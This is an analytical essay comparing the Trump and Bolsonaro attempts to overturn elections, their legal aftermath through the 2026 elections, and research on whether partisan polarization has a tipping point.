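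Bolsonaro's plan depended on the armed forces. Brazil's Federal Police concluded in a November 2024 report that he had shown the commanders a draft decree for overturning the election. The navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his troops. Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force refused, and both later testified about the proposal. Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate and a retired general, urged allies to attack the two men online. Bolsonaro says he only discussed measures the constitution allows.

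Two of the three commanders refused, and the army's refusal mattered more because the army has far more soldiers than the other services. The police also found a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes. They attributed it to Mário Fernandes, a retired general who worked in Bolsonaro's office, and concluded that soldiers had followed Moraes on 15 December before calling off the operation. Fernandes said he had only written down his thoughts. The court convicted him together with Vasques.

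The army was not always neutral. It let Bolsonaro's supporters camp outside its headquarters in Brasília for two months while they called for a coup. On 8 January they marched from there to the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema condenó a Jair Bolsonaro* reports that Moraes, in his vote at Bolsonaro's trial, put the number of invaders at more than 1,400. The capital's police did little to stop them, and that night soldiers kept other police from clearing the camp. But Lula took control of the capital's security within hours. Because he was already president, the rioters could no longer block a transfer of power, which the crowd in Washington had tried to do. They could only hope that the army would use the disorder as a reason to step in.

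### What the press could and could not do

American news organisations declared a winner without waiting for Trump, and Fox News, his favourite network, was the first to call Arizona for Biden. Reporters also exposed much of the plan. Six weeks before the election, *The Atlantic* described the idea of having friendly legislatures appoint electors, and the recording of Trump's call to Raffensperger became public a day after he made it. People therefore had fair warning of what Trump was attempting, which counts against the premise that attacks on democracy go unnoticed.

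Reporting did not convince everyone, though. Trump's campaign and party raised about a quarter of a billion dollars after the election, largely by telling supporters that Democrats were stealing it. In Brazil, false stories about the voting machines spread through social media and messaging apps. In an AtlasIntel poll after the January riot, about four in ten Brazilians did not believe that Lula had won more votes.

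### Two ways of counting votes

Brazil's electoral court runs elections for the whole country, counts the votes and judges disputes. In the United States, roughly 10,000 local authorities run elections under the laws of 50 states, and ordinary courts hear disputes.

Brazil counts votes much faster than the United States, which leaves a losing president less time to exploit uncertainty. Trump led on election night because several states counted mail ballots last. His campaign manager had warned him that this lead might disappear, but he claimed victory anyway and demanded that the counting stop. Bolsonaro also led early in his runoff, but Lula overtook him in less than two hours and won by about 2.1 million votes, or 1.8 percentage points. The court declared the result the same evening.

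American paper ballots make it easier to answer doubts about a result than Brazil's voting machines do. Georgia could count its ballots by hand, whereas Brazilian machines keep no paper record of each vote. But the machines print a tally at every polling station when voting ends. Parties can copy these tallies and add them up themselves, so a dishonest senior official could not easily invent a national total. People who distrust the machines still have no reason to trust the tallies, because the machines produce them.

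Dividing control of the vote count protects an election well while most officials are honest, but that protection weakens quickly as they become less so. Suppose a defeated president of Corvia needs officials in at least three of seven provinces to falsify their results, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing. He would succeed about 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if a single national official controlled the count. Now suppose threats and loyalist appointments raise each official's chance of agreeing to 30 percent. His chance of success would then be about 35 percent with seven provincial officials and 30 percent with one national official.

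Each official's willingness to cheat has tripled, but the chance of a stolen election has risen almost fourteenfold. The rise has no sharp threshold, yet an observer who looked only at whether elections survived could easily miss most of the erosion. Real officials also watch one another, and seven from the same party are more likely to give in together than seven independent ones, so the American system is probably less safe than this example suggests.

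### Punishing the presidents

The House impeached Trump within a week of the attack. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict him, ten short of the two-thirds needed before the Senate could bar him from office. A proposal for an independent commission also failed in the Senate, where it received 54 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Mediaite's *Jan. 6 Committee Releases Final Report*.

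Smith became special counsel in November 2022, and a grand jury charged Trump with four felonies on 1 August 2023. In the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that Trump was entitled to claim he had won and to challenge the results in court, but charged him with trying to overturn them by other means. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have immunity for many official acts, so prosecutors had to obtain a narrower indictment from a second grand jury. Trump won the November election, and Smith dropped the case because the department does not prosecute sitting presidents. Smith had concluded that the evidence was enough to convict Trump, but no trial jury considered it.

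On 30 June 2023, less than six months after the riot, Brazil's electoral court voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030. The case concerned his meeting with the ambassadors, where he had used his office and state television to attack the voting system, so the judges did not have to wait for the police to investigate the coup plot.

The criminal case took longer. Prosecutors charged Bolsonaro in February 2025, about 25 months after the attack on Brasília, compared with almost 31 months between the Capitol attack and Trump's first indictment. The charges included attempting a coup, attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law and belonging to an armed criminal organisation (O Jacaré, *STF publica acórdão que tornou Bolsonaro réu*, 2025). On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him and seven allies by four votes to one. He was sentenced to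 27 years and three months in prison (Cavalcante, *STF condena Bolsonaro a 27 anos e 3 meses de prisão*, 2025). A ruling by the court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2025), records that the conviction became final on 25 November.

The two countries therefore differed more in what could stop a case than in how fast they investigated. Brazil had a separate electoral penalty that needed no criminal conviction, and its former president had no comparable immunity. His movement continued to contest elections after the quick ban. His son Flávio ran in October 2026 and refused to concede when Lula won again, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

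### Whether Brazil's courts went too far

Moraes had several roles that a legal system would normally keep separate. He headed the electoral court during the election, supervised the criminal investigation, was an intended victim of the alleged murder plan and then voted at the trial. Two of the other four judges on the panel had close ties to Lula, Cristiano Zanin as his former lawyer and Flávio Dino as his former justice minister. Of the remaining two, Cármen Lúcia voted to convict Bolsonaro and Luiz Fux voted to acquit him. Fux argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because the defendants no longer held office. Bolsonaro had no higher court to appeal to.

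Critics see the trial as part of a longer expansion of judicial power. In 2019 the Supreme Court opened an inquiry into false news and threats against its members, without a request from prosecutors. Shortly before the 2022 runoff, the electoral court gave itself the power to make online platforms remove false claims about the election within two hours.

Defenders reply that the court acted because others would not. They considered the prosecutor general at the time, Bolsonaro's appointee Augusto Aras, unwilling to confront the president. The full Supreme Court approved the 2019 inquiry and refused requests to remove the three judges. Defenders also argue that if threatening a judge were enough to disqualify him, defendants could choose who tried them. *Responsabilização é condição da pacificação* (Strickland, Patriolino and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the trial Zanin upheld the plea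 deal of Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid and rejected complaints that the court had restricted the defence.

Transparency International Brazil's *Accountability for Coup Conspirators and Defense of Democracy* calls the evidence robust and finds no violation of rights that would justify an amnesty. This supports the result more than it supports every step the court took. The result looks sound because commanders Bolsonaro had appointed testified about the draft decree, and their evidence does not depend on Moraes being impartial. The objection to the court's methods is harder to answer, because a court that can start investigations, order the removal of speech and judge the accused has few checks on its own power. A future majority could use the same precedents against a lawful opposition.

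### Strong institutions or a few good choices

On one reading, both attempts failed because institutions were strong. Dozens of judges appointed by both parties rejected Trump's lawsuits. He could not dismiss them, or Raffensperger, the state legislators and Pence, who all held elected office. His plan needed the cooperation of at least three states, and none cooperated. In Brazil, the votes were counted quickly and Bolsonaro's allies accepted the result early, which left him isolated before he approached the commanders.

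The House committee leaned towards the other reading, crediting a "critical mass of honorable officials" and concluding that Trump's plan might have worked if enough of them had gone along. Van Langevelde and Hagedorn each cast a deciding vote, and colleagues from their own side voted differently under the same rules. Freire Gomes refused Bolsonaro, while Garnier, who held an equivalent post, agreed.

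To judge how much one person's choice mattered, we can ask who would have acted next if that person had given in. For Raffensperger, it would have been Georgia's courts and the other states. For Rosen, it would have been the leaders of his department, who had agreed to resign. The case for institutions is strong in both instances but weaker for the Brazilian army, because it is unclear how many generals would have obeyed a commander who supported the decree. Bolsonaro could also have chosen a different commander. He had replaced the heads of all three services in 2021, and Freire Gomes was his own appointee.

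Officials who face a similar demand in the future will know what happened to these people. Bowers lost a Republican primary in 2022, while Raffensperger won his and kept his office. In Brazil, the two commanders who had refused the demand testified at the trial, and Garnier was sentenced to 24 years.

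## What followed in the United States and Brazil up to 2026

The accumulative hypothesis implies that each shock weakens a democracy, so the next one should do more harm. But people may respond to a near miss by repairing the checks that almost failed. The United States and Brazil each had several years to make such repairs before their major elections in late 2026.

### Better rules and weaker deterrence in the United States

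In December 2022, Congress fixed the weakness that John Eastman's plan had relied on by passing the Electoral Count Reform Act. The act gives the vice president only a ceremonial role in counting electoral votes. It also raises the number of members needed to force a debate on a state's electors from one representative and one senator to a fifth of each chamber. The eight senators who backed objections in January 2021 would fall short of the 20 now required. State legislatures can no longer appoint electors themselves by claiming that the election failed.

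In January 2025 Vice President Kamala Harris presided over the count of the electoral votes that confirmed her defeat, and nobody objected. This was an easy test of the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, because Harris had already conceded. The act also covers only presidential elections. The House and Senate each judge disputes over their own members' seats, so the act did not protect the 2026 midterms.

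The penalties for the 2020 attempt largely disappeared. Jack Smith dropped his case against Donald Trump after Trump won the 2024 election. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people over the Capitol attack, shortened the sentences of 14 others and told the Justice Department to drop the remaining cases. In November 2025 he also pardoned Eastman, Rudolph Giuliani, Jeffrey Clark and dozens of others, although none of them faced federal charges.

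Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes, so a county official who falsifies a count can still go to prison. But anyone who breaks federal law to keep a president in power now has good reason to expect a pardon if the attempt succeeds. Although the reform made one method of overturning an election much harder, the pardons reduced the risk of every method that depends on federal officials.

### The fall in V-Dem's ratings

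The largest decline in American democracy scores came in 2025, four years after the Capitol attack, under a president who had won a normal election. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that the country's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent that year and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The score is more informative than the rank, since a small decline can move a country down many places when others have similar scores.

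Nord and colleagues found the worst damage in the legislature's ability to constrain the president. Their score for it fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century. Their ratings for civil rights and freedom of expression were the lowest in 60 years. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem did not class the United States as a liberal democracy, though it still classed it as an electoral democracy.

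The overall score was back at its 1965 level, but for different reasons. In 1965, much of the South still kept Black citizens from voting, but Congress was strong enough to pass a law against it. In 2025, far more people could vote, but Congress did little to restrain the president.

A country's index can fall this far without any change in its elections. V-Dem gives a quarter of the weight to elections and the freedoms around them (after rescaling that score), a quarter to checks and individual rights, and half to the two multiplied together. Suppose Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, scores 0.80 on elections and 0.90 on checks:

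0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.785

If the score for checks drops by a third, to 0.60, the index falls by about 25 percent, to 0.59, even though Corvia's elections are as good as before.

V-Dem's experts rate election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, so the 2025 values for the United States repeat those of 2024. V-Dem's report that the electoral parts of American democracy were stable in 2025 is therefore not evidence that American elections withstood Trump's first year back in office.

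In an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said Trump had suppressed democratic institutions in one year as much as Viktor Orbán had in about four years in Hungary and Aleksandar Vučić had in eight in Serbia. He said Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India took about ten.

Trump could move quickly partly because he faced weaker checks than earlier presidents. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and rarely opposed him, and the Supreme Court barred lower courts from issuing nationwide injunctions, which had blocked several of his orders. He still lost cases that mattered to him, including at the Supreme Court, which ruled against his tariffs.

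### Whether V-Dem overstates the decline

Little and Meng's doubts about expert ratings apply strongly to the United States. Many of V-Dem's experts are academics, and the administration was putting pressure on universities. These experts may be right to be alarmed, but their alarm could also affect how they rate institutions they know less well, such as congressional committees.

Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists at American universities, also found a decline. Their average rating of American democracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. This supports V-Dem's finding that democracy declined and suggests that the decline began quickly. But these political scientists belong to the same profession as many of V-Dem's experts and follow the same news, so they could share the same bias.

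The president's party lost heavily in November 2026, so American democracy looked healthy by the measures Little and Meng prefer, such as how often incumbents lose. V-Dem's low rating of Congress can also be accurate, because it concerns restraints on a president between elections.

V-Dem's findings also remain compatible with Daniel Treisman's estimate that a democracy as rich and old as the United States is very unlikely to break down. The country's decline was severe but fell well short of a breakdown under V-Dem's rules.

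### The midterms of November 2026

Before the midterms, some critics worried about proposed voter registration rules, and others feared that Trump would try to change the outcome directly, as he had in 2020. The House had passed the SAVE Act, which would require people to show documents proving their citizenship when they registered to vote, and the Senate began debating it in March. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that 52 percent of registered voters had no valid passport in their current name and that 11 percent could not access their birth certificate.

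Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterms. The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, which draws on several news organisations, reports that the interference experts had feared did not happen. Almost all the Republican candidates who had denied earlier election results lost, and none of them disputed their defeat. The losers included James Wiley, whose campaign to run Colorado's elections had centred on distrust of them. The day after the vote, an Arizona county official told his fellow Republicans that election denial had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026).

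Trump accepted the results at first. Later he asked on social media whether anybody believed the election had been honest, and claimed that the machines mattered more than the voters.

One of his advisers told CNN that the Democratic victory was "too big to rig". Opponents would have to overturn two results to take the majority from a party with 219 of the 435 House seats, but 18 to take it from a party with 235. Each result would involve its own officials, evidence and court case.

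David Becker, who heads the nonpartisan Center for Election Innovation and Research, doubted that the margin explained the quiet. He pointed out that some people make money from election conspiracy theories, and a large defeat does not remove that incentive. *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, credits voters with overcoming attempts at subversion. Because the think tank leans left, its praise for a Democratic victory needs independent support.

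Officials may have prepared so well that interference looked hopeless, or Trump may never have seriously planned any. Either would have led to the same calm, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Trump also had less at stake than in 2020, since he would remain president whoever won. The result is good evidence that American voters could still defeat the governing party, but weaker evidence that the system would stop a president determined to keep office after a narrow loss.

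The new Congress will help show whether the damage to the legislature is lasting. If Democrats use their return to power in January 2027 to investigate the administration, and officials comply, much of the fall in V-Dem's rating will have come from Republican loyalty to Trump, and a change of majority would be enough to reverse it. But if officials ignore subpoenas and courts do not enforce them, the election will have restored less oversight than the same result would have before 2025, which would be some evidence of hysteresis.

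### Brazil's disputed runoff

Brazil also changed its rules after 2022. The highway police and the electoral court agreed that officers could stop vehicles during the 2026 elections only for a concrete and imminent risk to life or safety. The police also had to warn the electoral authorities of planned road closures and suggest other routes, as Agência Brasil's *PRF estabelece regras para evitar bloqueios nas eleições de 2026* (2026) reports. The former head of the highway police had received a sentence of 24 and a half years.

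Jair Bolsonaro could not run, but his son Flávio came close to winning. Flávio led the first round but lost the runoff to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the first time a first-round leader had lost a Brazilian presidential election, according to Estado de Minas' *Posse de Lula será em 5 de janeiro* (2026). The later events in this table follow the sequence in RTVE's *Flávio Bolsonaro se declara "presidente electo de Brasil" desde EE.UU* (2026).

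| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 October | Flávio Bolsonaro leads the first round with 47.03 percent to Lula's 45.16 |
| 25 October | Lula wins the runoff with 51.78 percent to 48.22; Bolsonaro says he will ask for an annulment |
| 26 October | Bolsonaro softens his position and turns to complaints about Lula's campaign |
| 27 October | He leaves Brazil after a judge orders him to hand over his passports |
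| 28 October | From Miami he declares himself president-elect, then changes this to "leader of Brazil" within half an hour |

His main complaint was about a late extension of voting hours. Lula's campaign had told the Supreme Court that transport problems were keeping people from the polls in several cities. Just before voting was due to end at 5 p.m., Justice Cristiano Zanin extended it by two hours. The order first covered every polling station, but many had already closed, so Zanin limited it to those still open (*Flávio não reconhece vitória de Lula e tentará anulação do pleito* (2026)). Bolsonaro's own campaign had asked for more time in areas hit by heavy rain.

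The extension could not have changed the result. Voting machines recorded 34,393 votes after 5 p.m., according to electoral court data in O Dia's *Após fuga do Brasil, Flávio diz não se arrepender de nada* (2026), and Lula won by more than four million. Neves explains in *Flávio quer anular eleição* (2026) that Brazilian courts cannot annul a vote unless someone shows that an irregularity did harm. They order a new presidential election only if they invalidate more than half the votes, and the late votes were about 0.03 percent of the total.

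Bolsonaro also said it was mathematically impossible for Lula to have gained ten million votes between the rounds. But nearly 8 percent of first-round voters had chosen candidates who were no longer running, and fewer people abstained in the second round.

### Why the challenge failed

Flávio Bolsonaro's allies abandoned his challenge within a day. Diario de Pernambuco's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição* (2026) reports that four close associates, including the governor of São Paulo, had advised him to accept the result. Four parties that had supported him in the runoff recognised Lula's victory, as did his own Liberal Party in a statement signed by its president, Valdemar Costa Neto (Aquino, *PL, partido de Flávio Bolsonaro, reconhece resultado da eleição*, 2026). By the evening of 26 October, his campaign had stopped seeking an annulment and was relying on 20 requests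 to remove Lula for alleged abuse of power.

The earlier punishments seem to have influenced Bolsonaro's advisers. La Nación's *Reunión de emergencia, un guion descartado y el miedo a ser arrestado* reconstructs election night from the accounts of five anonymous witnesses. They recall one strategist warning him that "the last person who talked about electoral fraud ended up in jail." They also recall advisers urging him not to suggest fraud or tampering with the machines, because such claims had sent his father to prison and cost the party a large fine.

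Fear of prosecution may have affected what Bolsonaro said and where he said it, though it did not make him concede. On election night he attacked the voting hours. After reaching the United States, he called the election a fraud and said he had won. In Brazil, the prospect of punishment probably helped persuade politicians to accept the result if they had careers to protect. In the United States, however, most Republican candidates conceded even though Trump had pardoned the people convicted over the 2020 election. Punishment may therefore help get losers to accept defeat, but the comparison doesn't show that a democracy needs it.

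Supporters gathered outside Jair Bolsonaro's former home in Rio de Janeiro on election night and reacted angrily to the result, according to El País' *"Fraude" y tensión*. They had weaker grounds for disputing it than in 2022, because two judges whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court now led the electoral court. Flávio Bolsonaro had said in August that he trusted the court to be impartial, and he had promised three times to respect the outcome, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Flávio Bolsonaro disse que respeitaria resultado das eleições ao menos três vezes*.

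However, one outside check had weakened. In 2022 the United States recognised Lula's victory within hours. In 2026 Trump gave Flávio Bolsonaro refuge and supported his claim of fraud, although international observers had found the vote fair. El Pingüino's *Flávio Bolsonaro se proclama “líder de Brasil” desde Estados Unidos* reports that only Washington and Buenos Aires did not recognise the result. Foreign governments can penalise an illegal seizure of power, so democratic decline in a powerful country can also weaken the checks on leaders elsewhere.

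### Brazil's reliance on judges

The courts' conduct in 2026 gave critics new arguments. Zanin, who had been Lula's lawyer, changed the voting hours alone, at the last minute and from outside the electoral court, circumstances that would make even a sensible decision look suspicious. Alexandre de Moraes, who had overseen the case against Jair Bolsonaro, then ordered Flávio, the defeated candidate, to surrender his passports. The order came from a money-laundering investigation, in which Flávio denies wrongdoing, but its timing helped him present it as persecution.

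Evidence also suggests that the courts did not simply favour Lula. In September he told a rally that the electoral court should not try any trickery, because people knew what the court was capable of. The court's president ordered his campaign to take down the video and upheld the order in October. Correio Braziliense's *TSE retoma julgamento de ação de Flávio contra Lula por declaração* (2026) reports that Lula's lawyers defended the remark as free speech, much as Bolsonaro's supporters had defended their own remarks.

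Applying the same restriction to both sides makes it fairer, but judges still decide what candidates may say about judges. The electoral court's president counted 2,265 cases from the 2026 elections, according to Correio do Estado's *Flávio diz que é impossível reconhecer vitória de Lula*. In one of them, a judge suspended Deltan Dallagnol, a Senate candidate in Paraná, the day before the first round, and the court's president reversed the decision the next morning. Dallagnol won, and Tribuna do Paraná expected him to take office before the court decided whether he had been eligible (*Deltan pode virar senador sem TSE julgar recurso que pede cassação*).

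By 4 December a majority of the electoral court had voted to approve Lula's campaign accounts (Mendes (2026), *Maioria no TSE vota para aprovar contas de Lula e Alckmin*), and his formal certification was due on 10 December. The punishments for the earlier coup attempt were less settled. In Estado de Minas' *Valdemar sobre derrota de Flávio* (2026), Costa Neto, whose party will have 29 of the 81 senators, admits that it lost but threatens to obstruct Congress unless the people convicted over the 2023 riot get relief. Brazil's courts imposed much heavier penalties than American courts did, but politicians in either country can still undo those penalties.

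### Fast change while elections still work

Researchers often contrast gradual aggrandizement with sudden coups, but this contrast combines two differences: how many steps a leader takes to remove checks on his power, and how quickly he removes them. In 2025 Trump acted in many steps, mostly through orders and appointments that courts could review, but American democracy declined at a speed V-Dem has rarely recorded outside coups.

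Speed may make this kind of decline easier to reverse. Trump faced midterms 21 months after he returned to office. Orbán had four years before his first re-election, and he used them to write a new electoral law. A leader who weakens Congress and the civil service in a year may reach the next election before he has time to tilt it. But an early election helps only if voters want to stop him. Nayib Bukele also moved quickly in El Salvador, and voters re-elected him by a huge margin in 2024.

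Slow takeovers can also fail at the polls. Hungarian voters voted Orbán out after sixteen years, and Vučić conceded defeat in Serbia's parliamentary election on the day of Brazil's runoff, according to Euronews' *Brazil's Lula clinches election victory as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). V-Dem had classified both countries as autocracies for years.

Trump's two terms allow a rough test of whether earlier damage made the later decline worse. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in both 2017 and 2025, and the constitution was the same, but American democracy declined much more in 2025. By then several Republicans who had opposed Trump had left office, and the Supreme Court had given presidents broad immunity from prosecution. This fits the premise that damage accumulates. But Trump also pushed much harder the second time, signing more than 200 executive orders in 2025 compared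 with 55 in 2017. A stronger push and weaker resistance would each produce a larger decline, and their effects can't be separated using the yearly scores.

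## Whether partisan division has a tipping point

Many of the democracies in earlier sections, including Chile before the 1973 coup and Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, were bitterly divided before they declined. Partisan hostility could create the feedback that a tipping point requires, because each side's hostility gives the other a reason to be hostile in return. Several mathematical models predict that division can become very hard to reverse once it passes a certain level, but it is much less clear that this has happened in a real country.

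### What makes division pernicious

Pernicious polarization is the division of a society into two hostile political camps that each see the other as a threat to the country. McCoy and Somer (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies*, argue that it develops when differences that normally cut across one another align along a single divide.

Suppose religion, region and occupation each split the people of Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, into halves, independently of one another and of party. A voter then has a 7 in 8 chance of sharing at least one of the three with a randomly chosen supporter of the other party. If all three divisions come to match the party division, that chance falls to zero, even though Corvians are as varied as before.

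Each camp's attempts to protect itself can then confirm the other's fears. Suppose Corvia's government believes its opponents will jail ministers if they win, so it fills the courts with loyalists. The opponents conclude that the government never intends to leave, and some of them ask the army to step in. The government cites that request as a reason to purge the army. Both camps think they are acting in self-defence, and both now have good reason to be afraid.

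Believing that the other party would destroy the country differs from disagreeing with it about policy. Two parties can be far apart on taxes and still accept losing to each other. The belief also differs from affective polarization, which means dislike of the other party and its supporters. Someone can dislike the other party without believing that it would destroy the country.

### Simulated legislators and real votes

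In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why the COVID-19 pandemic had not united Americans. They simulated a small legislature with two equal parties, whose members started with random positions on ten issues. Members then shifted their positions toward those of colleagues with similar views and away from those of colleagues they disagreed with. The researchers varied the model's "control parameters", which Salon (2021) lists as party identification, intolerance for disagreement and extremism.

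A simplified version of the rule shows why party identification matters. Suppose two Corvian legislators from different parties agree on six of the ten issues, and legislators move closer whenever they agree on more than half of what they care about. If party counts as much as one issue, the two agree on 6 points out of 11 and move closer. If party counts as much as five issues, they agree on 6 out of 15 and move apart, although neither has changed her mind. They then have less in common, which pushes them further apart the next time.

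In the full model, this feedback produced sudden transitions that were hard to predict. Macy and colleagues also introduced a threat that gave all members a shared interest in responding. The threat brought the parties back together when polarization was low, but not once it had passed a critical level. *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a press release from Rensselaer, one of the universities involved, explains that lowering the control parameters again reversed the trend in some cases but not in others. The model therefore has hysteresis and, in some simulations, a point of no return.

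One of the researchers, Boleslaw Szymanski, told Salon that very deep division over all ten issues would be "very difficult to reverse" by democratic means. But the simulated legislators never face an election, so voters cannot replace them. The pandemic is an ambiguous test of the model because Americans disagreed about how serious the threat was, whereas the model assumes that everyone shares an interest in fighting it. And in March 2020 the Senate, the kind of small legislature the model represents, passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0. Macy and colleagues call for more empirical research on how to identify tipping points.

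Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, compared a model with the record of the US Congress. They used estimates of members' ideological positions, based on their votes, and a measure of how liberal or conservative the public mood was. In their model, a party responds to public opinion but also reinforces its own past movement.

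Suppose public opinion pushes a party one point to the right each term, and the party also keeps a fixed share of the distance it has already moved. If it keeps half, it settles two points from where it started. If it keeps 90 percent, it settles ten points away. Above 100 percent, it never settles and continues moving even if the public stops pushing. Leonard and colleagues found that polarization accelerates as self-reinforcement approaches a critical threshold of this kind. They concluded that Republicans appeared to have crossed it and that Democrats were approaching it.

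This is the most direct claim that real politicians have passed a tipping point, but the threshold comes from a model fitted to the histories of two parties in one country. Other models can fit similar data. *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (2019) accurately reproduced 60 years of polarization in Congress with a model in which the benefit of polarizing changes over time. If legislators polarized faster because donors or primary voters rewarded them more, polarization might slow once those rewards shrank.

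Votes in Congress are also an indirect measure of pernicious polarization, because a party can vote as a bloc without regarding its opponents as a danger to the country. In many parliamentary democracies, members almost always vote with their party, yet the parties transfer power peacefully.

### More friends and more hostility

In *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025) looked for a tipping point among ordinary citizens. They argue that people now have more close social ties than two decades ago, and that a society must split once the average number of ties passes a critical level.

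*A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* (Petrova, 2026) simulates people who each hold yes-or-no views on several topics. Two people who know each other are friends if they agree on most topics and enemies if they disagree on most. The simulation repeatedly picks a person and reverses one of their views. It usually keeps the change only if this lowers the person's social stress, which comes from disagreeing with friends, agreeing with enemies, or having friends who dislike each other.

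Extra contacts make such conflicts much more common, because someone with two contacts has only one pair who might fall out, while someone with five has ten. Above the critical level, the simulated people escape the tension by forming two large camps, whose members agree with each other on nearly everything and oppose the other camp on everything. Petrova also reports hysteresis, meaning that the camps dissolve only after the number of contacts falls far below the level at which society split.

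The tipping point follows from the rules of the model. *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation* (Pham, Kondor and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper that Thurner co-wrote, found that a critical level of connection must exist if people seek this kind of balance in their relationships. It is still unclear whether real people seek it strongly enough, and whether their number of contacts passed the critical level.

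Thurner and colleagues drew on two sets of surveys, described in Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025). In more than 27,000 American responses collected by the Pew Research Center, the share of people with consistently liberal views rose from 14 percent in 1999 to 31 percent in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6 to 16 percent. In another 30 surveys, covering 57,000 people in Europe and the United States, the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. The researchers say that polarization and the number of close friends both rose suddenly between 2008 and 2010, as smartphones and social media spread.

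A steady rise of 1.5 percentage points a year would produce the same increase between 1999 and 2017, so the figures for those two years alone do not show a jump. They also count people with consistent opinions, who need not be hostile to anyone. It is also uncertain where the tipping point lies. The Complexity Science Hub, the institute where the researchers work, puts it between three and four close contacts, while Petrova's account gives about five. The average of 4.1 friends is above the first estimate but below the second.

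The model's results are a reason to doubt that a real society would split suddenly. Every real society has some people with extreme opinions that never change. When Thurner and colleagues gave 2 percent of the simulated people such opinions, polarization began at fewer contacts but rose gradually.

Critics have focused on the claim that friendships increased. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026) reply in the subtitle of *More social interactions, more polarization?* that "the evidence is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, also doubt that people have gained close friends, citing the long debate about a "friendship recession". They think that weaker ties have multiplied instead, and that people in them care more about status. In Spanish school networks, they found that a larger share of weak ties correlated with more status hierarchies,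 which correlated with more hostility. But the data come from pupils, and rivalry at school may not work like rivalry between parties.

Mutz (2025), in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere*, partly supports Thurner and colleagues. She compared nearly identical American surveys from 1996 and 2020 and found that respondents in 2020 discussed politics with more people, including more who shared their views. But these contacts are not necessarily close friends, and two surveys 24 years apart cannot show whether the change was sudden.

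Other causes can produce the same result in a simulation. In *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), technology makes it easier to find and deal with like-minded people. Society then shifts from weak political identities to strong ones, and making such contact harder again does not easily reverse the shift. Because friendship, party loyalty and easier communication can each produce a tipping point in a simulation, we cannot tell from a simulation which of them, if any, does so in a real society.

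### What happened to divided democracies

Historical data at least show how often deeply divided democracies have declined. *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (McCoy and Press, 2022) identified 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy scored 3 or more out of 4 on V-Dem's polarization scale for at least two years.

| Outcome | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization fell below 3 and the country kept its democracy rating | 16 | Colombia 2009–2011, Indonesia 2000–2020 |
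| Polarization stayed high and the country kept its rating | 10 | Ecuador from 2007, United States from 2015 |
| The country fell from liberal to electoral democracy | 3 | Poland 2011–2016, Slovenia 2018–2020 |
| The country became an autocracy | 23 | Chile 1970–1973, Hungary 2010–2018 |

Half of the episodes therefore ended in a lower rating. The record has probably worsened since, because V-Dem has downgraded Mexico and the United States, which are both in the second row.

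The 16 recoveries show that countries can recover from a score of 3. In Bolivia, negotiations settled a dangerous dispute over regional autonomy in 2008. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court stopped a president from seeking a third term. But both countries later returned to pernicious levels, as happened after five of the other recoveries. The camps may never have fully dissolved, or new leaders may have found it useful to revive them.

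McCoy and Press do not claim that polarization caused the declines. To estimate its effect, we would need to know how often similar but less divided democracies declined over the same number of years. By their dates, 13 of the 26 downgrades came within four years of a country reaching a score of 3, while Mauritius kept its rating for 51 years. Such varied timing is hard to reconcile with a single level of division at which democracies fail. The researchers chose the score of 3 as a cutoff and do not test whether the risk rises sharply there.

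The count also stops when a country's rating falls, so it leaves out later recoveries. Uruguay is counted as a failure because its democracy collapsed in 1973, but it has been one of Latin America's strongest democracies for decades. In a broader study that includes autocracies, the Carnegie Endowment found 105 episodes between 1900 and 2020 in which a country reduced severe polarization, at least temporarily. Many of these followed a war, independence or a change of regime, upheavals too large for a reformer to recommend.

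The political scientist Yunus Emre Orhan tested whether dislike of other parties predicts democratic backsliding better than disagreement over policy does. He used 170 national election surveys from 53 countries, in which people typically rated each party on a scale from cold to warm, and compared the results with changes in democracy over five years. Greater hostility was strongly correlated with backsliding, but ideological distance between parties was not. The correlation does not show whether hostility or backsliding came first, since people may come to hate a party because it is dismantling courts.

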